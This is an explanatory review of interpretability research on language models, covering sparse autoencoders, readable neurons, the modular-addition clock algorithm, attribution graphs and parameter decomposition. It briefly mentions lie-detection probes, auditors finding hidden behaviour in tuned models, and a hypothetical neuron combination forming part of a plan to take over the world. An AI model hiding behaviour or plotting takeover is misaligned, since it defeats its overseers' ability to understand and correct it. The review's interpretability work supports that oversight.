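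Linear probes are an alternative to SAEs that take much less compute. To make a probe for lying, a researcher can record a model's activations on lies and on honest statements, then subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, like an SAE feature, but the researcher has to decide beforehand what to look for. According to a summary of the research on the blog Astral Codex Ten, which gives no figures, SAEs generally failed to beat simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection.

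Templeton and colleagues had reported better results for SAEs than for probes in a few case studies. They built each probe from the same handful of examples they had used to find the corresponding feature. They couldn't interpret any of the probes from the texts that activated them, and most failed to steer the model as intended. The comparison favours SAEs when examples are scarce. With plenty of labelled examples, a probe may well do better, and they left open whether the SAEs' advantage would matter in practice. The remaining case for SAEs is that they can find features nobody thought to look for.

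### Features in random networks

Most SAE studies judge features by automated scores, which can fail to distinguish trained models from random ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A random copy has learned nothing about language, so a good measure of learned features should give it a low score.

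For each SAE, they had a language model write explanations of 100 randomly chosen features. The same language model then saw texts with certain tokens marked, and had to judge from the explanation whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest model they tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, but in the smallest models the random versions did worse. Measures of how well the SAE reconstructed the activations were often similar for trained and random versions too.

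To check that the test could fail, Heap and colleagues ran another version in which they gave every occurrence of a token a new random list of activations at the input. Explanations then did little better than chance, so the interpretable features in the random networks depended on each token having a consistent representation. These features may come from sparse structure that text already has, which a random network passes on. If activations are a sum of feature directions, *Dz*, then multiplying them by a random matrix *W* gives (*WD*)*z*, which changes the directions but leaves the same few features active.

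Heap and colleagues found a difference that the usual scores did not capture. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected of more abstract concepts. In random models, features in later layers still responded to only one token or a few.

The result undermines the scores more than it undermines SAEs, and Heap and colleagues explicitly say it doesn't mean SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models. They also cite an earlier study of models trained on chess games that found considerably more meaningful SAE features in trained networks than in random ones. The result doesn't cast doubt on the Golden Gate experiment either, because a network with random weights predicts text very badly whatever its activations are, so no one could steer it into a coherent conversation about bridges. But researchers can test only a small share of millions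 of features this carefully, and they had relied on the automated scores for the rest.

### Collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model

*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes what is needed to apply the method to Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter model. Goodfire collected the residual stream at a single layer for 3 billion tokens, about half as many as in the English Wikipedia. The compressed activations filled about 33 terabytes, compared with about 2 terabytes for a trillion weights at 16 bits each.

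At 100 tokens per second, the job would have taken about a year, so Goodfire adapted an inference engine. Since the texts already existed, the engine could process many tokens at once rather than generate them one by one. It copied the activations to a spare area of GPU memory, and a separate process moved them to disk while the model kept running. The software also had to track which text each activation came from, because inference engines mix pieces of many texts for speed.

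A group of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second this way, so ten groups could finish in about six hours. Goodfire then trained an SAE on the activations and used its features to steer the model's written reasoning as it worked on code. A company can therefore afford to collect the data, but the quality of the features remains an open question, because Goodfire gives no figures for how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activations or how many of its features are interpretable. Rare concepts would be particularly difficult to capture, since one that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear only about three times in the data. Covering every layer would also multiply the storage by the number of layers.

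### Features and weights

A list of features describes activations, which are the results of a computation, so it doesn't show how the features affect one another. If a feature for code and a feature for errors are active on the same text, the first might help cause the second, or some earlier feature might cause both. The list is the same in either case. To tell them apart, a researcher has to examine the weights between the features, or change one feature and see whether the other changes. Attribution graphs try to do this on a larger scale.

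Steering shows that later layers respond to the Golden Gate direction, but not which weights make them respond or which earlier weights detect the bridge. Templeton and colleagues also suspect that models spread some features over several layers, so an SAE trained at one layer can miss the part that later layers add.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) instead presents a method meant to split the weights into separate mechanisms. In the pentagon network, *W* has two rows and five columns. The right answer is five matrices, each with one column of *W* and zeros everywhere else. When only feature 3 is present, deleting every matrix except the third hardly affects the network's output. Researchers can check this answer because they chose the five features themselves, which they can't do for a language model.

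## Whether individual neurons can be read after all

Nick Cammarata, who helped write the 2020 study that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, now thinks the field misread it. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), he argues that people can read most neurons in modern language models without first training a sparse autoencoder. He calls the essay informal and its claim a working hypothesis. He works at Goodfire, the company that collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, so his employer has a commercial interest in whether the claim is true.

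### A neuron for V shapes

AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons*, a text for beginners, gives the accepted view of neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which is that the neuron had learned two features, cats and cars, that were unrelated as far as anyone could tell. Cammarata looked at the same images again and asked what single feature they might share. His answer was a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he said this took him about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model.

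A shared property identified afterwards is weak evidence of what a neuron detects, because almost any two things have something in common. The V shape is stronger evidence because it also fits other images. The neuron fires for fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times also reports that it doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. The revision makes sense, because a pure V detector would not explain the fur and whiskers in the original study's generated images.

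Cammarata also withdraws the study's main example of superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature as a combination of those neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right shape.

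InceptionV1's last layer had looked even worse, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames weak tools and a design that made the later layers learn badly. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, using ordinary design improvements from later years, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

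Superposition predicts that a shortage of neurons makes unrelated things share them, so the small versions are evidence against it in this network. They don't overturn the toy experiments, where ordinary training did produce superposition. An image classifier may also differ from a language model, which has to handle many more rare, specific facts.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts detecting related things as it learns. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated, but the connection is clear from the neuron's history or from the intermediate step, "diy".

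The idea first appeared in a 2021 paper that Cammarata worked on, before he had watched neurons develop during training. He has since retrained InceptionV1 in its original design, picked the hardest-to-read neurons he could find, and tracked how they developed. They had spread into neighbouring concepts that made sense.

If a network assigns several things to the same neuron only because they rarely occur together, the grouping reveals almost nothing, and researchers need a second network to separate them. But if it groups them because they are similar in some respect, the grouping is a clue to what the network treats as similar.

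Finding the similarity can take work. In extracts that thezvi quotes, Cammarata describes a neuron in a leading language model that fired mostly on "pr" but also on strings of encoded web addresses and some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But when he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr".

Stories like this support his case, but they also show a possible bias. If researchers look harder at neurons that seem mixed than at those that seem clean, they will correct errors in only one direction. A neuron that seems clean because nobody has found its second function will still be counted as clean.

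### The two sides of a neuron

Cammarata's main figure for language models counts poles, which are the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity. Modern neurons have two sides because their activation follows the SwiGLU formula, swish(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*). The gate list *g* mostly determines whether the neuron fires, and the sign of *u* · *x* determines whether the neuron adds its output list *d* to the residual stream *x* or subtracts it.

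| *g* · *x* | *u* · *x* | Activation | Effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 | Adds a lot of *d* |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 | Subtracts a lot of *d* |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 | Subtracts a little of *d* |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 | Adds a little of *d* |

The two strong cases can arise in different texts, so they are worth describing separately. However, *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) gives the same formula for the whole block but uses only the gate part, swish(*g* · *x*), as a neuron's activation. That part never falls below about −0.28, so recording it alone doesn't distinguish the two strong cases.

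### The audits and the jump from 1.7%

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models of up to trillions of parameters, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. In GPT-2 XL, the older model that he and his colleagues studied at OpenAI in 2023, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning.

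The widely repeated comparison with 1.7% comes from the 2023 project. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, 1.7% is the share of neurons whose explanations captured over half of the variance in their activations (5,203 out of about 307,000).

| Audit | What it examined | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL | Explanation predicts over half the variance | 1.7% pass |
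| Cammarata, 2026 | 500 random neurons of GPT-2 XL | One main meaning | about 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Poles of Qwen3-32B | One main job | about 90% |

The first test is much harder than the other two. A neuron might respond only to ships and still fail it, because the word "ships" doesn't predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token. The 1.7% and 90% figures also come from different models, tools and units. As thezvi points out, nobody has shown a like-for-like improvement of that size.

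The two GPT-2 results are a fairer comparison because the network is the same. With 500 neurons, random sampling would move the 70% by only about 4 points either way, so the gap between 1.7% and 70% must come from better tools, a looser test or both. Nobody can say how much each contributed until someone applies the old test to the new explanations.

Counting poles instead of neurons also makes the share with one job look higher. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one job in 81% of neurons. Even those neurons can have two different jobs, one for each pole.

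Cammarata warns readers against taking the percentages too seriously, because they depend on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to people connected with him. The auditing tool had attributed unrelated functions to the Titanic neuron because it looked only at earlier text, while the neuron often fired just before the word "boat". In small samples that he examined more closely, the strong activations of about 97% of neurons weren't arbitrary mixtures.

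### Testing neurons by what they do

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. Cammarata is one of its five authors. Its headline measurements come from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, so the claim about trillion-parameter models still rests mainly on the essay.

They first tested whether weak activations matter by removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations in every forward pass. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. A loss of 2.00, for example, would rise to about 2.06, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by between 5% and 6%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, so an auditor who concentrates on strong activations sees most of what the neuron does.

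The average may hide exceptions. It did when researchers removed experts from OLMoE, where most of the damage fell on a minority of tokens. Tigges and colleagues separately discuss using "double-negative" activations to restore reasoning, and these seem to be the activations in the last row of the table above. Small activations may therefore matter more for reasoning than for ordinary text.

Next they asked how many different things a neuron does. They didn't simply check whether the texts that activate it look alike, because that depends on what counts as one concept. Instead they worked from the neuron's connections:

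1. On a text where the neuron fires, trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. This gives a small circuit around the neuron, or subcircuit.
2. Work out what the subcircuit does.
3. Repeat this for other texts and group similar subcircuits into modes.
4. Measure how much each mode affects the model's output.

Most neurons had a single mode, or one with far more effect than the others. The rest had a few. For example, one neuron for Colorado also has a rare tornado mode. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

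A grouping method can find a few tidy modes in almost anything. Heap and colleagues' experiments with random networks showed a similar problem with automated scores. Tigges and colleagues therefore include random directions as baselines. A random direction in activation space blends many neurons, so if neurons are special, the same analysis should give a much messier result for it. If the results for neurons and random directions looked alike, the tidiness would come from the method. This comparison matters more than any count of modes to the claim that neurons are the natural unit, but the paper's abstract has no figure for it.

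### Predicting when a neuron fires

The last group of tests used AI agents, which ran experiments on a neuron and wrote a short description of it. In the detection test, a judge model read the description and used it to distinguish texts on which the neuron fired from random texts. The judge was right 95% of the time.

Random text makes this test fairly easy. A description that says only "geography" would separate passages about Colorado from most random passages, even though it doesn't identify the state. The accuracy also means less for a neuron that fires rarely. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is wrong about 5% of those passages and 5% of the rest. The judge would correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 4,995, so only about 2% of its flags would be right.

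The simulation test was more demanding. The researchers removed a neuron, which raised the model's loss, and then replaced its strong activations with values that a model predicted, token by token, from the neuron's description. This undid 73% of the increase in loss that the procedure could repair. The remaining 27% might come from small errors in the predicted strengths, or it might include cases that the description leaves out.

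The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Because they had to invent the text rather than select it, this is good evidence that they had found something each neuron responds to, but it can't show that they had found everything. If a neuron's second mode accounts for one in a thousand of its firings, a random sample of 500 firings has about a 61% chance of missing it.

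### What a neuron adds

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 23 November 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron may respond to many kinds of text, but it always adds a multiple of the same list *d*.

To put such a list into words, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output. The lens averages these effects over many contexts. For a given layer, thezvi explains in *No Space Like J-Space*, it gives the average causal effect of a change in the residual stream on the model's eventual outputs. In simplified form, the scores for the tokens in the vocabulary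 are

scores = *U* *J* *v*,

where *v* is the list to be read, *J* is the layer's average Jacobian, and *U* is the final matrix that turns the stream into token scores. To read a neuron, a researcher puts in *d* for its positive side or −*d* for its negative side, and looks at the tokens with the highest scores.

Suppose one unit of *d* raises the score of "John" by 0.5 on average. If the neuron's activation is 4, the lens predicts that the score will rise by 2, which multiplies the odds of "John" by about 7.4. An activation of −4 would divide the odds by the same factor.

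Shone and Dunlap's own example is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It promotes "John" when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the Gospel writer John. The texts that activate it look unrelated, and an automated description of them doesn't mention John. "John" is on the neuron's negative side. When the neuron's gate is open, its activation is negative, so it subtracts its output list, which promotes "John".

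They present three findings, each in reply to an old objection to studying neurons:

- A neuron often fires on unrelated inputs. However, it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
- Representations seem to change from layer to layer. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them.
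- Facts seem to be spread over many neurons. It did usually take changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to that fact.

The 1% is a share of cases, not the share of neurons with two meanings, so it isn't comparable to the 2–4% of poles that Cammarata didn't understand. A neuron with unrelated functions on its two sides could pass in every case, because it never adds and subtracts *d* at the same time.

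The J-lens has limits that bear on this result. It averages over contexts, so opposite effects can cancel out. If adding *d* raises a word's score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the lens gives zero, although the neuron matters in every context. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the lens as a first-order approximation, which assumes that effects grow in proportion to the change that causes them. The paper analyses the resulting bias and reports that a modified version is significantly better at finding the concepts a model uses on the way to an answer.

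The lens also picks out concepts the model is ready to put into words. According to thezvi's account of the original paper, automatic tasks may leave no trace in the part of the activations that holds these concepts, and removing that part impairs internal reasoning but leaves most abilities intact. A neuron might therefore make a clear verbal contribution and also have effects that no list of words describes.

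Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword searches. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in tuned models.

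### The objections

Reactions to the essay ranged from calling it merely fine to comparing it with the major moments of scientific history, as an anonymous OpenAI employee did. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

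The November papers partly address this. A vague description can fail the tests of predicting activations and repairing damage, however "one concept" is defined. Grouping subcircuits also means judging the computation instead of the texts. But someone still has to decide how similar two subcircuits must be to count as one mode.

Other work supports Nanda's impression that mixed neurons exist. *DUNE* (2026) describes three neurons in Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model. One responds to web styling and conversational prose, another to passages on chemistry, biology and software, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The third still had an automated interpretability score of 0.93, so a high score doesn't rule out a mixture. The researchers picked these neurons as illustrations, and Cammarata argues that larger models learn narrower neurons, so these three examples can't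 refute his estimate for Qwen.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the essay's title. Its model is designed to keep only the strongest activations. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons, then used each description to sort 20 texts by whether they activated the neuron, with 86.6% accuracy. That was 43% better than for an ordinary model with the same loss, which implies about 61% accuracy for the ordinary model, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o-mini's limitations can't fully explain the gap, because it did well on the sparse model's neurons. If ordinary neurons are as clean as Cammarata thinks, using a stronger model to describe and sort should close most of the gap.

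Nanda's second objection concerns completeness. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects might look harmless and yet be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Neither paper answers this objection, and their results make it more concrete. Descriptions leave about a quarter of the repairable damage unrepaired, some neurons have rare modes, and facts survive the loss of individual neurons. Someone who wants to prove that a model can't do something has to account for all three.

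Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to the essay with a parable instead of accepting its conclusions, according to IBTimes UK. Thezvi thinks he has become slightly less pessimistic about AI. A verbal description of a neuron's strong activations comes closer than a list of weights to the Deep Blue standard in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, but it still describes only part of what each number contributes.

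The new work has also had little independent checking. Head Topics quotes Steven Boykey Sidley, a visiting professor at Rhodes University in South Africa, who points out that the essay hasn't been peer reviewed. Goodfire published the companion paper on its own website, and Anthropic published Shone and Dunlap's study on one of its blogs. The two studies come from different companies, though, and use different methods on different models.

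Arora, Wu and colleagues presented a narrower, peer-reviewed result at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Their paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described with as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. The paper shows that neurons can be a good unit for tracing a computation, but it does not show what share of them a person can read.

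### From readable neurons to a readable network

In the Transformer Circuits Thread in July 2024, Olah asked how understandable pieces could add up to an understanding of a whole model. He was asking about features, but the question applies equally to neurons. Ring-1T has about 40 million neurons, or about 80 million poles. If 2–4% of these could not be explained, as in Qwen3-32B, that would be between 1.6 and 3.2 million poles. The model computes about 1.5 million neurons per token. Keeping only the strongest 7.8% of activations, as Tigges and colleagues did, would leave about 117,000 per token to follow.

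Anyone can use the weights to calculate the connection between two neurons. If neuron A adds (1, 2) to the stream and a later neuron B has the gate list (3, −1), each unit of A's activation changes B's gate total by 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1, leaving aside normalisation. But 40 million neurons form about 800 trillion pairs. Most of these connections may be negligible, and Arora and colleagues' circuit suggests that a single task can depend on few neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for such groups of neurons on a larger scale and cites Cammarata's essay as a motivation.

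Clean neurons also don't eliminate superposition, because they all write to the same residual stream. Ring-1T's stream has 8,192 entries, with nearly 5,000 neurons for each entry, so the neurons' output lists have to overlap. If 117,000 neurons wrote equally strongly in random directions, the combined interference along any one neuron's direction would typically be nearly four times as large as that neuron's own contribution. Training can arrange the directions better than chance, but later neurons probably have to rely on many earlier ones whose outputs reinforce each other. That would fit Shone and Dunlap's finding that facts are spread out, and it means one neuron's effect depends on what the others are doing.

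A transcoder is a second network that imitates a feed-forward block using a few learned features at a time. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many of these features are "neurons in disguise", each matching a single neuron, and that the most active neurons are about as interpretable as the features. The features that didn't match neurons varied from one training run to the next, but they included many interpretable concepts that no neuron represented, so researchers may need other units as well as neurons.

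The neuron count excludes attention, which accounts for nearly a quarter of the weights Ring-1T uses on each token and determines which earlier words influence a given position. A complete list of neuron descriptions would leave that part of the computation unexplained.

A good description can also fail to show what a unit does on a particular text. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when they adjusted it. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, three features all seemed to be about blue, and the researchers could tell them apart only by looking at more examples and at their effects on later features. These were learned features rather than neurons, but neurons with similar descriptions could cause the same problem.

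Cammarata expects the work to become easier. Each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could mean, like a word filled in on a crossword, so mapping the whole network might be easier than looking for one broad concept such as deception. The same constraint gives him a partial reply to Nanda's socks example. If a combination of two neurons matters, it must affect later neurons or the output, where a complete map might reveal it. But the combination could act through small contributions to many neurons, none of which would stand out.

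He says the idea that neurons might be most of what interpretability needs is highly speculative. A team could test it on one small model. They would describe every neuron, then use only the descriptions and the connections between neurons to predict how deleting particular neurons would change the model's answers to new questions. They would then delete those neurons and compare the model's answers with the predictions.

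## Recovering an algorithm from the weights

Researchers have come closest to such a complete account in a network that only adds. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 20 = 120, which leaves a remainder of 7.

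The network has a single layer with 512 ReLU neurons, a residual stream of 128 numbers, and about 227,000 weights. It takes the two numbers and an equals sign as input and scores each of the 113 possible answers. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right, so it can't just have memorised its training pairs.

### Addition on a circle

The network places numbers around a circle and adds their angles, much as one adds hours on a clock face. Call the two numbers *a* and *b*, and let *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*:

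1. The token table turns *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the coordinates of a point at angle *wa*. It does the same for *b*.
2. The attention and feed-forward blocks combine the two points using identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

3. For every possible answer *c*, the output weights compute

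   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*).

4. The network does this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results. The answer with the highest total wins.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens when *c* is the correct answer.

For 100 + 20 with *k* = 14, each step of 1 is a turn of 44.6°. Not counting whole turns, 100 is at 140.2° and 20 is at 172.0°. Their coordinates are (−0.768, 0.640) and (−0.990, 0.139), and the identities in step 2 give (0.672, −0.741), the point at 312.2°. The number 7 is also at 312.2°, so its score is 0.672² + 0.741² = 1.

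One frequency isn't enough, however. Eight steps of 44.6° make almost exactly one turn, so 15 lies only 3.2° from 7 and scores nearly as well. The other four frequencies separate them:

| Answer *c* | Score from *k* = 14 | Total from all five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 23 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer gets a higher total than 23 does. These totals count the five frequencies equally, which the network does only roughly.

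### Removing frequencies

Other algorithms would also give the right answers, so Nanda and colleagues had to check that the network uses this one. They rewrote its output scores as a sum of waves of different frequencies and deleted some of the waves. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while deleting any of the other 51 did no harm. When they deleted everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, apparently because the rest of the output was slight noise.

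They also found that the weight matrix from the neurons to the answers consists almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. Removing those ten directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from random guessing. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing their activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3%.

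That leaves 79 neurons without a good formula. The account still goes far beyond a list of descriptions, because someone could use it to write a working replacement for most of the network. It also doesn't require any single weight to mean anything, since the waves appear only along whole rows and columns of weights.

Once the researchers knew the finished algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. The network memorised its training pairs early but did badly on other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it suddenly improved. This delayed improvement is known as grokking. The circular algorithm had been developing since about pass 1,400, and the sudden improvement came when weight decay removed the memorised answers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, researchers have demonstrated this kind of measurement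 most completely in grokking. However, the measurement requires already knowing the final algorithm, and Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when a sudden change would come. Their analysis also took a lot of manual work for one small network with one task.

### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Other researchers later named this algorithm the clock and found networks that use a variant, the pizza. A pizza network averages the points for *a* and *b* instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the sum of the two angles, so the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on the same line, like a cut across a pizza.

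*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, for example, the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 5 identify any number from 0 to 14. Only 8 leaves remainders of 2 and 3, respectively. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, such as 7, 15 and 23 in the table, and the frequencies together leave only one.

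This is compatible with the trigonometric account, because the identities describe the steps a clock network takes and the remainder theorem describes what clock and pizza networks have in common. But two people can fully understand the same weights and still disagree about which algorithm the network has learned.

### Three routes to larger models

A language model has no single task and no known formula to look for. Researchers have tried three main ways to recover its mechanisms, each with a different tradeoff.

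| Approach | What it explains | Size of model in the main study |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs | A substitute model, one prompt at a time | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size unpublished |
| Parameter decomposition | The original weights | 67 million weights |
| Weight-sparse training | A model trained to be readable | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights |

### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) replaced a model's feed-forward blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single block, but each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one.

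The copy is rough. For an 18-layer test model, the copy with the largest transcoder produced the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, counting only those where the original was right but less than 80% confident. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back what the copy misses as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and hold attention and normalisation at the values the original computed. The copy then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

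With attention held fixed, the features affect one another through multiplication and addition. If a Texas feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a feature for saying "Austin", it contributes 1 to that feature's input. An attribution graph shows these contributions for one prompt, from the input tokens to the answer. A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the features and other nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, but tens of thousands of connections can remain.

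Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method, using 30 million features, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model then in commercial use. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the original model uses the intermediate step, because the result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

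Another graph showed Haiku planning a rhyme. Before the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and suppressing the "rabbit" feature made it end the line with "habit". The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some words.

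The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in these cases, they say they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The published examples are the successes, so they don't show what a typical graph looks like.

Attention causes many of the failures. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because the name appeared earlier. It can't show why the model attended to that name, because the method takes the attention pattern as given. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph leaves out how the model picked out the correct date. Unusual text also causes failures. In the graph for a garbled request for malware, almost all the nodes for the garbled words were error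 nodes.

The substitute can also respond differently from the original model when researchers intervene on it. Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. Researchers therefore still have to test the hypotheses they draw from an attribution graph on the original model, as they did with Sacramento.

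### Parameter decomposition

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, it is natural to look for them there. Parameter decomposition looks for them by splitting the weights into pieces. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists four requirements: the pieces must sum to the original weights, each piece must be as simple as possible, the network must use as few pieces as possible on each input, and removing any combination of the pieces unused on that input must leave the output the same.

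The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). It estimates from gradients how much each piece matters on a given input, keeps only the top few, and trains them to reproduce the model's output. But every piece is as large as the whole model, so a thousand pieces would take a thousand times the memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reduced the memory needed by splitting each matrix into rank-one pieces. Each piece has one column and one row, like a rank-one LoRA addition. The row determines which activations the piece responds to, and the column determines what it adds to the output.

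The requirement about combinations excludes false explanations. Suppose two pieces contribute 3 and −3 to a score. Removing both changes nothing, which could suggest that neither is in use, but removing only one changes the score by 3. The stochastic version tests for this by removing a random amount of each supposedly unused piece. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) added a search for the most damaging combination of removals and trained the pieces to withstand it.

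Their study was the first to apply the method to an entire language model, apart from its token tables. The model has four layers and 67 million weights, about a fifteen-thousandth as many as Ring-1T. The method split the model's 24 matrices into about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needs an average of 205 at each text position. The number of active pieces hardly changed when the researchers allowed up to eight times as many, whereas the features of transcoders kept splitting into narrower ones. The method also handles attention, where most of the pieces span several attention heads, which are the parallel sets of queries, keys and values in a layer.

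The original model has a loss of 2.71. Using all the pieces together gives 2.72, but using only those that the method marks as necessary for each text gives 2.94. The original model reached 2.94 after about 12% of its pretraining computation, so the explanation misses much of what it learned later. Removing supposedly unused pieces can also change the output. A 20-step search for the worst removals changed it moderately, but a 320-step search changed it drastically.

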